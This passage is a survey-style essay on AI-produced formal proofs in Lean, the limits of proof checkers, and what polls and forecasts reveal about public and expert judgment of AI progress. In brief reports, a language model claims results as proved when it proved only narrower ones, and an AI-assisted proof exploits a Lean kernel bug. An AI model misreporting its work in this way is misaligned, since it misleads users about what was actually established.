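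A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false. If the statement is false, the search for a proof will fail and someone will probably notice. If it is too easy, the search will succeed and the mistake can go unnoticed. The reverse is true when a model is trying to refute a conjecture. The misstated Fermat theorem, for example, has a valid disproof. Because a false statement can't be proved, a proof can also be evidence that its statement is right. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the existence of the proof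 by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. If one of these definitions described the wrong group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof would not reveal a definition so broad that it let in groups that don't belong.

### Erdős problem 124

A correctly proved statement can also be easier than the one people cared about. This happened in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to solve problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems within hours.

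The problem can be pictured with coins. There is one coin for each power of each chosen base. If the bases are 3, 4 and 7, base 3 gives coins worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, base 4 gives 1, 4, 16 and so on, and base 7 gives 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether one can pay every sufficiently large amount exactly whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1) for the chosen bases d add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

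With the coins worth 1, the answer is yes. Suppose we add the coins in order of value, and the next coin is worth x. For each base d, the coins already used add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first unused coin of that base. Since dᵉ is at least x, this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding up over all the bases gives at least x − 1. So if the earlier coins can pay every amount up to their total, the new coin leaves no gap, and together they can pay every amount up to the new total. Repeating this step covers every whole number.

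The version in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li leaves out the coins worth 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor. The sum for each base is then smaller by 1, so with three bases the earlier coins may add up to only x − 4, and gaps can open. With bases 3, 4 and 7 one can no longer pay 5 or 8, and showing that the gaps eventually stop takes a much harder argument. The formal statement that Aristotle proved allowed the coins worth 1. Bloom distinguished the version with those coins from the harder one, which was still open at the time.

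Someone who read that an AI had solved a decades-old problem and that Lean had checked the proof would have been right to believe the proof but wrong about how impressive it was. Lean doesn't check how impressive a result is, so correcting that mistake took somebody who knew the 1996 paper.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much a formal proof can do when the statement is right. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The question is whether any setting of the variables satisfies the whole list. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better, meaning that there is a constant c greater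 than 0 such that every algorithm needs time 2ᶜⁿ. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis.

On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is 2 to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n).

The factor multiplying n here shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of proportionality of 1, the factor is 1 at n = 2¹⁶, 1/2 at n = 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 at n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

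A layperson can test many algorithms by running them, but that wouldn't work for OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the choices in OpenAI's paper, that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so running the algorithm could never show that it is faster than trying every setting, and only a proof could show that the hypothesis is false.

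OpenAI published a Lean proof with the paper. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read the formal statement and reported the next day that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider did not judge the written proof and did not need to, because Lean's kernel had checked the formal one.

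Other evidence followed quickly. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also formalized in Lean. Its page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler versions of the proof for human readers. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist and co-author of the Computational Complexity blog, had not gone through the proof when he wrote on 28 October that the hypothesis was "toast". He knows the field far better than almost anyone else who read the news, but at that point he relied largely on the same indirect evidence as they did. In the blog's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous human proofs in his field and trusted their authors and other readers.

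The formal proof showed that the hypothesis was false, but specialists were still needed to explain why and to work out what becomes of the results that had relied on it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its new manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. For the refutation, these experts included Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Fortnow points out, for example, that the algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, though a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might well have expected an improvement.

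### How much a person has to read

The statement of this refutation was short enough for one specialist to check, but others are much longer. Xena reports that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet define some of the objects involved. De Moura has argued that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, since a reader can click on any term and inspect its definition. That is an advantage over a paper, but checking 10,000 lines this way would still take a long time, and the reader would have to know geometry as well as Lean.

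A simpler mistake is to assume that the Lean code covers a paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered these main results, but readers could easily assume so because each paper was published with some Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the same problem on its owners' website. Six checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

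Even when a formal theorem matches the written one, its proof may differ from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and translating a written proof faithfully. An AI asked only to find a proof may change a faulty step until Lean accepts it, leaving the fault in the written version. They argue that this gap exists in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but this result covers all possible texts and gives little indication of how often translation fails in practice. Their objection matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its steps, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement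 is right.

Software can help with faithful translation. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that translate statistics papers into Lean step by step, while separate agents compare each statement with the original. Wang tested it on the uncorrected versions of three published papers that were later publicly corrected. In all three, it found the known error at the step identified in the correction, along with other problems that Wang confirmed by hand. When the same language model used Lean without this system, it reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. Its Lean proofs were all valid, but a user who read only its report would have been misled.

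Some subjects have been slow to benefit from formal proof because specialists leave so much unsaid. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow discusses a well-known proof that comes down to one formula. Claude could formalize the clever part without much trouble. The hard part was showing that a computer can evaluate the formula in a reasonable time, which Fortnow considers so obvious that he didn't mention it when he presented the proof in January 2025. By the time he published the post, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a result of the kind he was discussing, so this obstacle may not last long.

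A person without a powerful computer also has to trust someone else to run the check. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Mistakes in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that another programmer had written in a different language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof was invalid because it exploited an error in Lean's kernel. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

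*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) uses the case to criticize independent checkers. Paulson knows of none that caught an error the main kernel had missed, and he compares running one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. In de Moura's more favorable account, the two programs had different bugs, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design. This illustrates Goldman's point that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert could have disagreed.

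Lean's developers have added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent and the software running it works properly. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), users can now run a proof through all the included checkers with one command. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

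The checker was ready just in time for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The long written draft came with a proof in Lean, and Breitner describes how people rushed to run that proof through con-leche. Mathlib had contained a statement of the hypothesis for years, so mathematicians could read the statement long before there was a proof to check.

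## What surveys and forecasts show about public judgment

Few people will run a proof checker or read a referee's report, so most of the public has no direct evidence of how well AI does research. According to the underestimation claim, these people think AI has progressed less than it has. Pollsters and forecasters can test that claim without asking anyone to judge a proof.

### Errors in both directions

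The symmetry objection to the underestimation claim is that people who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones will make mistakes in both directions. They will underrate a model when they doubt its valid derivation and overrate it when they believe a bogus one. The judging claim doesn't establish which mistake will be more common.

The acceptance rates from earlier make the objection more precise. Suppose people estimate a model's accuracy, p, by the share of its answers that they accept. They will overestimate the model if they accept more wrong answers than they reject correct ones, and the two kinds of mistake cancel out when

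p = f/(1 − h + f).

In the multiple-choice experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, h was about 0.86 and f about 0.78 for untrained adults, which puts the balance at 85%. People like them will overrate models that are right less than 85% of the time and underrate models that are right more often.

Suppose a model improves from 40% to 95% accuracy. These people accept 81% of the old model's answers and 86% of the new one's, so they overrated the old model by 41 points and underrate the new one by 9. They perceive a 55-point gain as a gain of about 4 points. The symmetry objection therefore holds for how good people think AI is, but not for how much they think it has improved. As long as h and f stay fixed, they see only the fraction h − f of any real improvement. People who miss progress in this way already thought AI was excellent before it improved.

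If newer models make more convincing mistakes, people may even see an improvement where there is none, as in the earlier calculation of approval rates. Poor judgment alone is therefore not enough to predict that people will underestimate AI. They would also have to form their beliefs mainly from answers they have read, not from the news, and keep making much the same mistakes in judging those answers as models changed. Or they would need a separate reason for doubt, such as distrust of AI companies or a bad experience with an early chatbot.

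### Hopes, fears and beliefs about capability

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known comparison of public and specialist opinion from Pew, an American polling organization. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a randomly recruited panel, weighted to match the US population, and 1,013 AI experts found among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. The expert results represent only those who replied. Pew published the report in April 2025 but collected the responses between August and October 2024, before OpenAI announced o3.

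The experts were far more positive. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, against 11%. These answers don't show that the public underestimates AI. The questions were about whether AI will be good for people, and someone who expects it to become enormously powerful may well answer no.

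Other questions deal more directly with what AI will be able to do. The table combines figures from the main report and Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same study.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
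| Fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 43% | 31% |

The public expected less of AI than the experts did on some questions and more on others. For example, 40% of the public thought that AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, which 48% of the experts considered unlikely. If people underestimated AI because they can't judge expert work, they should expect too little of it especially in the learned professions. The figures for lawyers fit that explanation, but the public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among teachers and doctors. Jobs also depend on law, cost and custom, so these answers only roughly indicate what people think AI can do.

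Depending on the occupation, between 13% and 26% of the public said they were unsure how AI would affect it, and those answers don't count as underestimates. The experts' answers also can't establish whether the public is right, because the experts study AI rather than law or trucking, many of them make a living from AI, and nobody can check a 20-year prediction yet.

Later polls mix up the same things. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey that asked how AI would affect people's abilities. In that survey, 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% thought it would make them better. For solving problems, the figures were 38% and 29%. A respondent might answer "worse" because they expect AI to solve problems so well that people get out of practice.

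The wording of YouGov's survey *Artificial Intelligence* is better suited to testing the underestimation claim. It asked Americans how capable AI would be in a decade compared with people who do various tasks professionally. For translating languages, 57% expected AI to be better than the professionals and 14% expected it to be worse. For creating software, the figures were 44% and 19%, and for diagnosing medical conditions they were 32% each. Medical diagnosis is the hardest of these tasks for a layperson to check, which fits the invisibility claim, though people may also be reluctant to have a machine do a doctor's job. Still, a public that thought AI had stalled would be unlikely to expect it to overtake professional programmers.

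### Forecasts that events can settle

Forecasts with a date attached can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who give the Forecasting Research Institute precise forecasts of this kind every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

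LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public on whether AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

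Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 14 months after the survey closed. All three groups had thought such an early success unlikely, and the public did no worse than the other two. This counts against the invisibility claim. If people underestimated AI because they lacked expertise, the gap between the public and the other groups should have been widest here, since few questions about AI are further beyond an ordinary person's competence.

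This result needs careful interpretation, though. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't show that a forecast was bad. Some people who gave low numbers were considering the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, so they may have doubted the timetable more than the mathematics. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, and few of them could referee a paper in number theory. The question also came with background material that most people never see.

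But specialists in the mathematics made similar mistakes. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute, which offers the prizes, said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch reviews his own predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of approximate solutions. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took 7 months. Gasarch could follow the subject but still did not foresee how soon AI would settle it. These are anecdotes, and people tend to retell their surprises, but the judgments from 2025 and 2026 were both too pessimistic about AI.

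The pessimists saw no reason to think that progress would carry over from problems they had seen AI solve to harder ones. One told LEAP that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The optimists looked at the same Olympiad medals and expected the trend to continue. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and a quarter at 10% or less, so the experts disagreed far more with one another than they did, on average, with the public.

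The public did expect less than the experts on some other questions. Experts predicted that about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI by 2030, up from 3% in 2022, while the public predicted 21%. The public predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 15% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts predicted 25% and superforecasters 45%. The public and the experts agreed on AI's share of US electricity. The public therefore had lower forecasts for how widely scientists and drug companies would use AI, but not for whether it could do the hardest mathematics.

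Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. In a summary of LEAP's first results, the Forecasting Research Institute described industry leaders as far more optimistic than both the experts and the public. A pollster who treated those leaders as the standard would find that nearly everyone, including the experts, underestimates AI. The exact question can matter as much, because asking people what they expect a panel to conclude about AI is different from asking what they believe themselves. The institute revised its report after readers objected to the framing of a question that had people predict other people's judgments, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

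### Other reasons to see little change

Even if a good poll found that the public underestimates AI progress, people's inability to judge answers would be only one possible cause. Many people never ask a question hard enough to show the difference between a new model and an old one, and many use free models that are weaker than the best ones.

An experiment could separate these causes by showing people both models' answers side by side. People who missed the improvement only because they use a weak model or have never asked such questions should then notice it, while people who can't judge the answers should not. The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Voters on Arena ranked clearly better models higher, although many may have been responding to style, while readers of medical answers accepted doubtful advice almost as often as good advice. So the inability is real, but it can only distort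 the opinions of people who read such answers, and few people ask a chatbot for a research-level derivation.

People may also judge AI by what it has changed in their own lives, and this is often reasonable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will be limited less by progress in capabilities than by how fast people and organizations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether testing could be faster, for example by simulating part of it on computers, and which institutions would have to change.

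The LEAP forecasts are consistent with this. The experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 5% in 2030. A patient who concludes that AI has changed little about the medicines they take would be right about those medicines, and the experts would agree. The widest gap in the Pew table, on productivity, may have a similar cause. In 2024, AI researchers had tools that were useful in their own work, while AI had barely affected most people's jobs.

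Kapoor and colleagues also see a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with better models. If the gap is real, users whose work is mostly open-ended see little improvement partly because AI has improved less at their tasks.

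All of this is compatible with large gains in capability. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. A person who judges AI by its effects may be right about those effects and still learn of a new capability years late. That delay doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to take a prescription, but it may matter a good deal to a legislator who has to prepare for the capability.

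### The Riemann hypothesis as a public signal

A famous problem lets people notice progress in a field they can't follow. They don't need to understand the Riemann hypothesis to know that mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years and that there was a prize for a proof. Specialists had also considered it important long before AI existed, so no company could have chosen an easy problem and called it hard afterwards.

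The news reached readers well outside mathematics. RealClearPolitics' *AI & Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on a site for American political news, links to an editorial that the Guardian published a week after the announcement. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), a column on a sports and culture site, opens with the death of mathematics, which the columnist had read about on Reddit, Twitter or some blog. The columnist then dismisses the announcement because it "could have been pre-IPO". Considering an expert's interests is one of Goldman's tests for novices, and Anthropic did have shares to sell. That interest is a good reason to want more evidence, but not to think the proof wrong.

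Specialists also used evidence that anyone could understand. On the day the proof was announced, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson bet in a post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), that it would stand. He had not read its 17.4 million lines of Lean. His reason was that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted so far, while several without one had. Few columnists, though, would know where to find that record.

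Without such evidence, a true report and a false one look alike. In August 2026, Howlett had to explain in Scientific American (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*) that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Readers who believed in August that AI had proved the hypothesis overestimated AI, while readers who had learned from the correction and disbelieved the same claim in November underestimated it.

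Famous problems also make progress look more sudden than it is. Before November, AI had proved a weaker result, that certain points lie at most 3/8 away from the line on which the Riemann hypothesis places them. According to Aaronson, this result had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Someone watching only for solutions to famous problems would have missed this step. Even people close to the subject can be surprised in this way. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away.

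The proof's effect on public opinion is harder to determine. On 21 November, the day after the announcement, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. Even a large majority for "yes" would be hard to interpret, because people who had never heard of the proof could give that answer. Only the same question asked before the announcement could reveal a change. Whether a proof impresses people may also depend on what they think mathematics is. In September 2025, 48% of the respondents in YouGov's *Fields of Knowledge* thought that humanity had already discovered most or all of mathematics, and some of them may see a new theorem as a minor addition.

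LEAP can better measure a change because it repeats its questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time LEAP repeated a question, one from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. That wave came before the Riemann proof, so comparing it with the next wave could show whether answers changed after the proof.

### Two specialists on P versus NP

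Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes social media users who, within three days of the Riemann news, feared that AI would now settle P versus NP and break the encryption that protects bank accounts.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow explains the problem with an example from Facebook. Suppose you have to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. If somebody hands you a list of 300 names, you can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. If P equals NP, a fast method exists for this and for tens of thousands of equivalent problems, and it might break encryption. If P does not equal NP, no such method exists. Nearly everyone expects the second answer, and a proof of it would break nothing. The alarmed users had noticed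 a real advance and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in the direction of too much AI and not too little. (They may turn out to be right to worry for another reason. Aaronson is virtually certain that AI companies are holding back important results in cryptography, though he is much less sure what they are.)

Aaronson and Fortnow both accept the Riemann proof and believe that P does not equal NP, but they disagree about how soon someone will prove it. On 25 November, after an evening of watching new proofs appear online, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". On 3 December, Fortnow repeated his long-held prediction that he won't see one in his lifetime "by man or machine".

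Aaronson changed his mind because of the kind of theorem AI had begun to prove. To show that P does not equal NP, one has to show that no fast method exists, and results of this kind, called lower bounds, have been extremely hard to get. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses two proofs, released on 23 November by Anthropic and OpenAI, of a conjecture that researchers have regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables there is a quick way to calculate the determinant, and the conjecture was that there is none for the permanent, using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic proved that an n × n table needs at least about

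exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c greater than 0. Any power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so this eventually exceeds every power of n, though it is far below the 2ⁿ or so operations that the best known method takes.

In October OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do fundamentally better. The proof shocked Aaronson, who had never expected any lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

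Fortnow knew the same news when he wrote. He argues that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that researchers can't even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He knows of no good approach, and compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

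A commenter named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so anyone sure that AI will fail must also be sure that human mathematicians would have failed for centuries. Patrick added that the Kepler conjecture once looked hopeless for the same reason, because a proof had to rule out every possible way of arranging spheres in space. This is a fair reply to one half of Fortnow's argument, and the November results also ruled out infinitely many methods at once. But those methods could only add and multiply, whereas a general algorithm can do anything a computer can. Fortnow's other point, that an approach is missing, still stands for general algorithms.

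Both men can judge the proofs far better than the public can, but their forecasts still differ. Goldman's tests give the public little help in deciding which of them to believe, since the two have similar credentials and neither is selling a model. Track records may not help soon either. A proof tomorrow would refute Fortnow's prediction, but without one, confirming it will take decades, and Aaronson did not define "not far."
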